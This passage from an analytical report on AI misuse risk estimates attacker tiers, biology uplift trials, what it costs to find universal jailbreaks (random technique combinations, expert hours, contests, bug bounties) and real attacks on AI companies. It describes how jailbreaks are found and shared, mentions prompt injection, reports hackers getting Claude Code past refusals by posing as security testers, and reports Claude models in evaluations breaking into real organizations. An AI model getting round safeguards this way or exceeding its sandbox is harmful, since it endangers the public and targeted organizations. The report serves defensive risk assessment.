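| States | 3 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.0054 | 0.006 |
| Total | | | | 0.0374 | 0.206 |

Small teams account for 80% of the risk here, although novices outnumber them fifty to one. Halving the teams' chance of getting past the safeguards would reduce the risk by 0.015, over seven times as much as stopping every novice.

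Novices look more important in the last column, though. Without safeguards, they would pose as much risk as the small teams. The safeguards remove 98% of that risk, so the small remainder is not a reason to stop testing for novices.

States would get past the safeguards nine times out of ten. If a state's attack did ten times as much damage as anyone else's, states would be the largest source of risk, at 0.054. Even then, a slightly better filter would hardly reduce that risk. The developer would need a much stronger defense, which may be very expensive or impossible to build.

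The ranking is also sensitive to its inputs. If there were two small teams instead of twenty, states would rank first even with equal losses. If a better model raised the novices' added chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0015, novices would match the small teams.

Nobody knows the real values well enough to rule out changes of that size. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 518 chemical, biological and radiological plots by non-state groups that apparently intended to release an agent. Only 11 of the plots, all chemical, caused 100 or more casualties. But these figures don't measure how many more people would try if they thought a model could help.

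### How tiers leak into one another

The calculation so far treats the tiers as separate, but attackers share their methods. Suppose a skilled person publishes a workaround for the filter, and the novices' chance of getting past it rises from 0.02 to 0.3. The risk from novices becomes 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.0001, or 0.03, the same as the risk from the small teams. The total rises from 0.0374 to 0.0654, even though the novices have learned only where to find the workaround.

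Testing a filter on unaided novices can be very misleading, because it measures their chance of beating the filter before anyone helps them. A filter meant to stop novices should have to withstand people who are much better at jailbreaks, at least if those people would share what they find in a form that others can copy.

The developer can limit the damage by reacting quickly. If the workaround works for only a tenth of the period, and attempts are spread evenly over it, the novices' average chance of getting past the filter is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.048. Their risk then falls from 0.03 to 0.0048. Monitoring forums for new jailbreaks could therefore help as much as a stronger filter. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because novices may rush to use a workaround while it lasts, and they keep any answers they got.

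Stolen weights can spread in the same way. If a thief publishes them, everyone's chance of getting past the safeguards rises to 1 and the total risk rises to 0.206, between five and six times the original figure. More people might also try once they heard about it. The risk would stay high for as long as the model remained useful to attackers.

### What novices gain at a computer

Researchers have focused mostly on measuring uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed the six attributes.) The participants worked on eight sets of difficult tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours.

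Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under one condition, usually on a single task. Those with AI could switch between several leading models from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers.

The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. That figure seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5, from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%.

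Novices using models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, so the comparison doesn't show how well experts would do with AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that people could get more out of the same models with practice.

The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key research paper, and think this left less for the models to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

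Almost 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. But some had experience testing or prompting language models, so these biology novices were not necessarily new to getting past filters. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which launched with ASL-3 protections. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence about the ordinary safeguards of early 2025 than about dedicated biology filters.

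Amazon's trial was much larger and found less. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 people with a little training to draft attack plans for one of the four kinds of weapon. In most scenarios, the participants played a lone attacker with $7,500. Some used only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

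The model provided what the researchers call material uplift only for radiological weapons, and the results for biology were the least concerning. Amazon added safeguards and found on retesting that the model no longer crossed the threshold.

The threshold was demanding enough that a model could help novices noticeably and still not meet it. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant and be at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who used it to revise. Anthropic's much smaller trial with Claude Opus 4 found a large gain in biological planning, but it used a different model, task and grading system.

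### What they gain in a laboratory

Someone with a good plan still has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models without their misuse filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

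Among participants with models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) of those without. These numbers are too small to rule out a sizable effect in either direction. Participants with models got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

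*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from transcripts and notebooks that bad advice was to blame as well as a chatbot's inability to teach manual skill. The original analysis of one task had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. The new analysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found that only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked.

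If those 29 are the right comparison, up to 41% succeeded at the manual part of the task, instead of 21%. Those 29 may have been more able than the other participants, who wouldn't necessarily have done as well with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. The 2025 trial probably understates what a novice could do with a current model, but someone would have to repeat it to find out by how much.

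Manual skill may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic techniques with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

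The laboratory trial fits these estimates fairly well. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. More than half of each group learned to grow cells, but very few completed the full sequence. The trial is good evidence about what a novice can do in a month, but weaker evidence about what a determined novice attacker could do in a year.

### What experts gain

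A model might help even experts who could plan an attack without one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the best model scored 43.8% on the virology troubleshooting test, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialties.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes AI agents that beat the typical expert at some design and laboratory automation tasks. A specialist who can recognize a good answer could learn a lot from such an agent.

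Trials with experts have had mixed results. According to Gupta and colleagues, a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which wasn't statistically significant. Newer models do better. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 tests, reports that participants planning a virology task made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

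AI may help experts most by letting them do more work, rather than by teaching them new facts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let expert users test and refine far more designs than before. A quiz or a two-day planning exercise would mostly fail to measure this help. No laboratory trial comparable to the one with 153 novices has tested experts.

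These results are easy to misread because most are ratios, while the risk calculation uses differences. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and an expert's from 5% to 6%. The novice's relative gain is far larger, but the expert's absolute gain is over a hundred times the novice's. Novices can therefore improve most on tests even when the model adds more risk per expert.

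Better laboratory work also doesn't produce a proportional increase in attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. A smaller increase makes sense, since an attacker also needs materials, a motive and a way to avoid getting caught.

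On balance, the evidence supports testing small, competent teams more often than developers do now. Most trials recruit novices, partly because safety policies cover them and partly because they are easier to find. A trial with graduate students working in groups would test people who can already do the manual work and might need only a model's advice.

### Can the people who gain most steal the weights?

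Google recommends only Security Level 2+ for models that help with weapons, partly because it thinks the people who would gain most from these models are unlikely to be skilled at stealing them.

That claim is probably true of the people it describes. A lone graduate student with a few thousand dollars is much more likely to try a jailbreak than to break into Google. But the claim leaves out more capable thieves who might pass the weights on.

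In the invented example, publishing the weights would raise the total risk by about 0.17. If there is a 5% chance that somebody steals them and a quarter of thieves would share them widely, theft adds about 0.002, no more than the novices did originally. If the chance of theft is 40% and half of thieves would share them, theft adds about 0.034, more than the small teams did.

Some thieves would probably keep the weights to themselves. A state would lose its advantage by sharing them, and a company that stole a competitor's model would want to hide the theft. But criminal gangs usually steal to sell, and an extortion gang's main threat is to publish. An employee who objects to secrecy might publish the weights on principle. Google's argument is therefore strongest for spies and weakest for gangs and insiders, whom Security Level 2+ is meant to address anyway.

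The argument also depends on what the model can do. Google defines its critical level for these weapons by how much a model helps people with low or medium resources, and it has no higher level for a model that mainly helps well-resourced teams. Such teams could benefit most from the model and also be capable of stealing it. Anthropic suggests roughly RAND SL4 for that situation.

Weight security should be judged against the most capable thief who might use the model or let others have it. That thief can be in a higher tier than the people the model helps most.

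### When other models are less protected

Developers that take other companies' models into account, as Google does, are reasoning about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do. On this view, if another model is equally capable and easier to misuse, a stricter filter annoys customers without stopping anyone.

This can change the result substantially. Suppose the small teams in the example already have an open-weight model that raises their chance of success by 0.004. A new model that would raise it by 0.005 adds only 0.001, so its contribution to the risk falls from 0.03 to 0.006.

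An unprotected alternative makes a safeguard less useful only against attackers who can use that alternative. A team with a programmer can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A novice who has only used a chatbot app may not be able to, unless somebody else hosts the modified model. A filter that makes little difference to skilled teams could therefore still be worth keeping for the novices it stops.

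It's also difficult to agree on what people can already do. Zhang, who wrote the attacker taxonomy, warns that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The trials with novices don't provide one. Their control groups had no AI models, so the trials measure how much AI helps in general. To find out what one more model adds, researchers would have to give the control group the best model already freely available.

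Even a good baseline changes over time. If each of ten successive releases makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous release did, every developer can call its own contribution small, but together the releases make success about 2.6 times as likely.

OpenAI faced this question in 2025 while preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other open-weight models had similar scores. The similar scores didn't rule out marginal risk, and OpenAI's report concluded that the release could still add new capabilities relevant to biological risk.

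Marginal risk is a stronger argument when attackers will keep their access to the alternative model. Published weights remain available, but a closed model with a weak filter may have a strong one next week, and attackers who relied on it will look for another model. A developer that wants to justify a weaker safeguard this way should name the alternative model and the attackers who can actually use it, then check again whenever that model or the developer's own improves.

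A company can accept the argument in one area and reject it in another. Anthropic won't commit to pausing alone, but it plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. A filter burdens a company much less than a pause, so it can be worth having even if it stops only the attackers who wouldn't switch to another model.

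## How much effort does it take to get past a model's misuse safeguards?

To estimate the risk from a group of attackers, a developer needs to know how likely they are to get past the safeguards. Nobody can measure that directly, because attackers don't report their failures. Testers therefore attack the model themselves and record how much effort it takes, in money, hours of expert work or number of attempts. The developer can then compare that effort with the resources of each attacker tier.

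### A price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, put a dollar figure on this effort in July 2026. Its researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). From the more than 100 million possible combinations of these techniques, the researchers picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500.

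They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they first tested each combination on eight requests in a domain, then on 24 new ones. If it succeeded on at least half in both rounds, they ran it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

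| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than the random ones. On Grok, 77% of the expert's worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to either model, so a similarly skilled attacker could expect to need one or two tries against Grok and two or three against Gemini.

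The $58 figure is the total cost of the random search on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it's reliable, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first jailbreak in a given domain. Excluding biology, the estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of getting past Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, while the second method puts it at $206. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain, but Timm and colleagues counted any attack that works in at least one domain, and they found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

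The estimates also depend on how efficiently the attacker searches. Gemini's median cost across the domains ranges from $285 to $3,300, depending on how many quick checks the attacker makes before testing a combination thoroughly. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption tested, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

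A lone amateur could afford even the higher figures, but these cover only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit. Somebody who can't program would have to copy a finished jailbreak or spend much longer searching by hand. The results suggest that in July 2026, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not reliably stop an opportunistic attacker with some programming skill, at least outside biology.

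In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, but the automated graders that judged each answer may have missed one. When the researchers checked a sample against human judgments, the graders had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, an attack that works every time would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal.

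The graders probably miss fewer of the clearest cases, and the expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, some of the zeros in biology may be due more to successes the graders missed than to the safeguards. Grader errors are less likely to explain the clean results in the other domains. Human reviewers checked 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no real successes.

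### Putting a lower bound on the cost

A search that finds no universal jailbreaks can still give a minimum estimate of the effort needed to find one. Suppose a share p of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random picks miss all of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5% if p is 0.3%.

The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the combinations work, or one in 334. An attacker who picks at random would have to test at least 334 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues multiply this number by the cost of each test to get a lower bound of $14,200 on the attacker's average cost.

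The researchers' $14,200 estimate is an average, so they go too far in calling it the least an attacker would have to spend. If one combination in 334 works, an attacker who tries only 100 has a 26% chance of finding one and spends less than a third of the expected cost. The researchers also give the same figure for every model without a universal jailbreak, although their formula includes the price of a query, which should vary between models. The figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

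A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to combinations of these 67 techniques. The 1,000 failures provide little information about how long an attacker who invents new techniques would take to succeed.

FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but running them at this scale would have cost too much. Any determined attacker would adapt, so the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence about casual and opportunistic attackers, but provide little evidence about more sophisticated ones.

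FAR.AI's test could not detect a large difference in robustness between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It found no universal jailbreaks in either model. But Anthropic had already tested both with an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns and try again when blocked. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, this attacker succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5, on mostly simple cyber tasks.

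FAR.AI uses its results in a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defenses that other companies have already publicly described and deployed, such as filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. A model that passes may still be insecure, so the standard works as a pass mark for the lower attacker tiers, but a developer claiming protection against skilled teams needs other evidence.

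### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured the effort of skilled attackers more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse and apply it to the first model, but over seven hours to develop a new one for the second.

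That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but seven hours is only one working day. The second model's safeguards should stop a casual attacker, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But a skilled, motivated person can easily spend a day on it, and a small team can spend weeks. By late 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

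The time needed also varies by type of misuse within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gives figures of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company that quoted only the biology figure would make its other safeguards look far stronger than they are. In data from a public competition, the institute also found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into defenses.

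Newer results mostly concern cyberattacks. In spring 2026, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

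The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with the institute's results, because the institute's experts could adapt their attacks and ran some of their tests before OpenAI's final fixes. These models probably resist people who combine known techniques, but a specialist with a day or two may well get past their safeguards.

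An expert hour is a rough unit. The institute publishes only a few measurements, and each depends partly on luck. Its team has also practiced on leading models for years, so a skilled outsider might take several times as long. That would stop an impatient attacker, but not one prepared to work for a month.

OpenAI has since strengthened its models. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures seem to cover only the models' own refusals, not the filters around them. They also can't be converted into hours of attacker effort, because an attacker can keep looking for a request that Astra doesn't refuse.

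### Counting attempts

Public competitions provide much larger samples. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 AI models. About 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% (about one message in 333) for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% (about one in nine) for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Participants varied widely in ability. They sent over 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of them, or 26%, ever succeeded. Those who did averaged about 133 successes each. The overall success rate therefore overstates what most participants could do and understates what the best could do. Organizers could make these contests more useful for threat modeling by publishing separate success rates for beginners and top participants.

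The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by an international group of researchers, gives a much higher figure for skilled attackers. According to a November 2025 update, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had roughly a 7% chance of success.

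That figure comes from AI developers' own results for "prompt injection", which usually means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. An attacker may use these instructions to make someone else's AI assistant act against its owner's interests. The finding is good evidence that skilled, persistent attackers often succeed, but only indirect evidence about users seeking help with a weapon.

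A single success is also much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan estimates that one attempt at biological misuse has a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who needs 50 answers would have to make about 1,700 attempts at a 2.9% success rate, which gives the developer plenty of opportunities to notice. With a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, the attacker would need about 67 attempts.

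### What bug bounties add

SC Media reports that participants in the bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks.

The reasoning behind FAR.AI's lower bound applies here too. If 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, finding one probably takes an average of at least 330 hours of similar work. This is a stronger result than FAR.AI's for the middle tiers, because bounty hunters can adapt and have a financial reason to persist. However, the estimate still weights every participant's hour equally, and the best attackers may be many times faster than the rest.

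A thousand hours is a lot for one person, but a team of 25 working full time could match it in a week. The result is therefore evidence that Fable 5 resists skilled individuals and perhaps small teams, but it isn't evidence about states. This limit matters because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5, a closely related model, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Outsiders also have to trust the company's account of what the bounty hunters found. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements prevent researchers from publishing jailbreaks. They also complain that developers judge the severity of the findings in private and have an incentive to play them down. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which offers an independent alternative, but the complaint is still reasonable.

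In June 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product. An independent expert with access to the outputs could settle the question more convincingly.

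### What the price leaves out

All these measurements are of the effort to find a jailbreak, but an attacker can spread that effort over many requests. If an expert takes seven hours to find a universal jailbreak and uses it for 50 requests, the effort is about eight minutes per request. If ten people share the jailbreak and each make 50 requests, the effort falls to less than a minute per request.

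In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any changes (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

An attacker can also switch models. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon doesn't have to spend $14,200 to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards if $102 is enough for Grok 4.5's. The relevant price is the lowest one among the models that are good enough for the attacker's purpose. FAR.AI's researchers did something similar when preparing their test. They used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests, and they had open-weight models rate the requests because closed models often refused.

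An attacker who switches to a model with weaker safeguards gets worse help if that model is also less capable. FAR.AI measured whether models complied with a request, not whether their answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm. A $58 jailbreak could therefore be less useful to an attacker than a more expensive one for a better model. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse until society is better prepared, even if similar abilities eventually become available elsewhere.

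Account bans make the search more expensive, and FAR.AI's prices don't include them. Suppose a developer bans an account after 20 suspicious requests and each new account costs the attacker $30. If random combinations succeed as often as they did on Grok, an attacker would test about 16 to find one that works. At eight requests each, those tests would use up about seven accounts and add $210 to the original $58. Testing 334 combinations would use up about 134 accounts and add around $4,000.

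OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, so the model may become harder to break the longer an attacker searches for a jailbreak. Neither measure does much to stop someone who starts with a working jailbreak and a new account, unless the developer can recognize the jailbreak in use.

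## Who has attacked AI systems so far, and does AI blur the tiers?

Testers can measure how much effort an attack takes, but only real incidents show who has carried one out. In the public cases since late 2025, the attackers range from a few people with a contractor's login to hackers whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state. There is no public evidence that any of them obtained model weights.

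| Case | Attacker tier | What the attackers reached | Resources | How firmly the attacker is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opportunistic | Use of an unreleased model | A handful of people and one contractor's login | Access demonstrated to a reporter; members not named |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | Skilled professionals | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and internal code | A security company using Claude; under 72 hours | Certain, since the researchers came forward |
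| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Skilled professionals | Sales, personnel and IT systems | A well-funded startup using AI agents; under 12 hours for the route that worked | Certain, since Cathedral came forward |
| OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | Insider | Recorded conversations, according to prosecutors | An employee's access and a small recorder | A named defendant, who pleaded not guilty |
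| Espionage through Claude Code, reported November 2025 | State-linked | Some of about 30 target organizations | State sponsorship and a commercial AI tool | Anthropic's attribution |
| Copying of Claude's answers, reported February 2026 | Rival developers | Answers, not weights | Thousands of accounts | Anthropic's attribution |

### A contractor's login

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because it was so capable at cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people in a private Discord chat gained access the same day. One of them worked for a contractor, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with that person's credentials.

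The access is well established, because Bloomberg's account is based on screenshots and a live demonstration. It's less clear what the group did with the model. A person familiar with the matter said the members used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters it was investigating and had no evidence of activity beyond the contractor's environment.

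Most of the group belongs near the bottom of any scale of skill or money. Yet it succeeded where the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies failed, because it had a login and the criminal didn't. RAND would class the contractor as an insider, in OC3, and the friends as amateurs. A company that plans only for amateurs should ask how many people outside its own staff have a login they could share.

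Anthropic had also leaked material that spring without any attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, reports that a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos early and that the company accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool Claude Code.

### Professionals with AI agents

Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 with help from Claude Opus 5. They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they reached internal systems in less than three days. They took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. According to *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (The Express Tribune, 2026), the researchers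 say they also got into the internal code repository before reporting the flaws.

In October, the startup Cathedral similarly targeted Anthropic's systems, under an Anthropic program that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral wrote in a draft report that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

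Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said it never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to a minimum.

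The 12-hour figure also seems to cover only the route that worked. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting, Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

The attackers were not amateurs, although even several days would fit within RAND's time limit for one. Cathedral had raised $160 million, though nobody has published what this operation cost. It also had permission, so its staff could be detected without risking prison. A criminal gang would have had to work more carefully, or steal what it could before Anthropic noticed.

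Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the report for the Post, thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. A senior US official worried that if a few young founders could do this, foreign rivals might soon be able to as well. That inference is reasonable for business systems but weaker for model weights, because Cathedral failed against the software Anthropic had built itself.

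### An insider, possibly working for someone else

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using a hidden device to record conversations. Staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from. It also put a camera in the room, and the FBI said the camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

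The engineer pleaded not guilty to the single count and will go on trial on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). OpenAI found no sign that the engineer took weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings from OpenAI on the engineer's computer, made throughout September, many touching on possible trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) summarizes both sides' filings. If the prosecutors are right, somebody was recording for weeks before staff noticed. Limits on outgoing data would not have prevented the loss, because the recordings would have captured knowledge rather than weights.

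The accused is known, but the attacker's tier is still unclear. An employee acting alone falls into OC3, while one working for a state could be part of an OC4 operation. Prosecutors have described the engineer's frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged the engineer with espionage. The defense says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. A judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government when granting bail in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, but that ruling did not decide guilt.

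This uncertainty is a problem for any threat model that treats the two kinds of insider differently, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does by excluding insiders who work for a state. A company may not know which kind it has even after an arrest, because the recorder behind the television looks the same in either case. It can only choose controls that would work against both, such as searching meeting rooms for devices.

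### States and rival developers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, and they did not steal anything from Anthropic itself. Anthropic said they broke into a small number of the targets and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

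Anthropic was highly confident in its attribution but published little technical evidence that outsiders could check. State sponsorship also doesn't make this an OC4 operation, since a few operators with a commercial AI tool might have carried it out with no more resources than a criminal gang has.

Rival developers have targeted the models themselves through distillation, collecting a model's answers in bulk and training their own models on them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists distillation, along with leaks and theft, as a risk that the company's security has to address. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

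That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. A limit on each account would not have stopped the copying, so Anthropic had to recognize that the accounts belonged together. These attackers are hard to place on RAND's scale because they needed money, many accounts and engineers who could train a model, but hardly any hacking skill. Anthropic's accusation also doesn't establish that the Chinese government, rather than just a Chinese company, was involved.

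### Why state operations are missing from the record

Any list of public cases will undercount state operations, because most of these cases became public in ways that spies avoid. Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own break-ins. The Mythos group's access became public because someone described it to a reporter. A state that steals something valuable has a strong reason to keep quiet, since the victim would change its defenses if it knew. RAND's national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the Soviet bugs in American typewriters went undiscovered for years.

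Victims can miss even attackers who make little effort to hide. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of the company's test transcripts, which found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organization. According to PBS, two of the three organizations said they had not noticed. They learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic had kept a record and told them, whereas a foreign intelligence service would not notify its victims.

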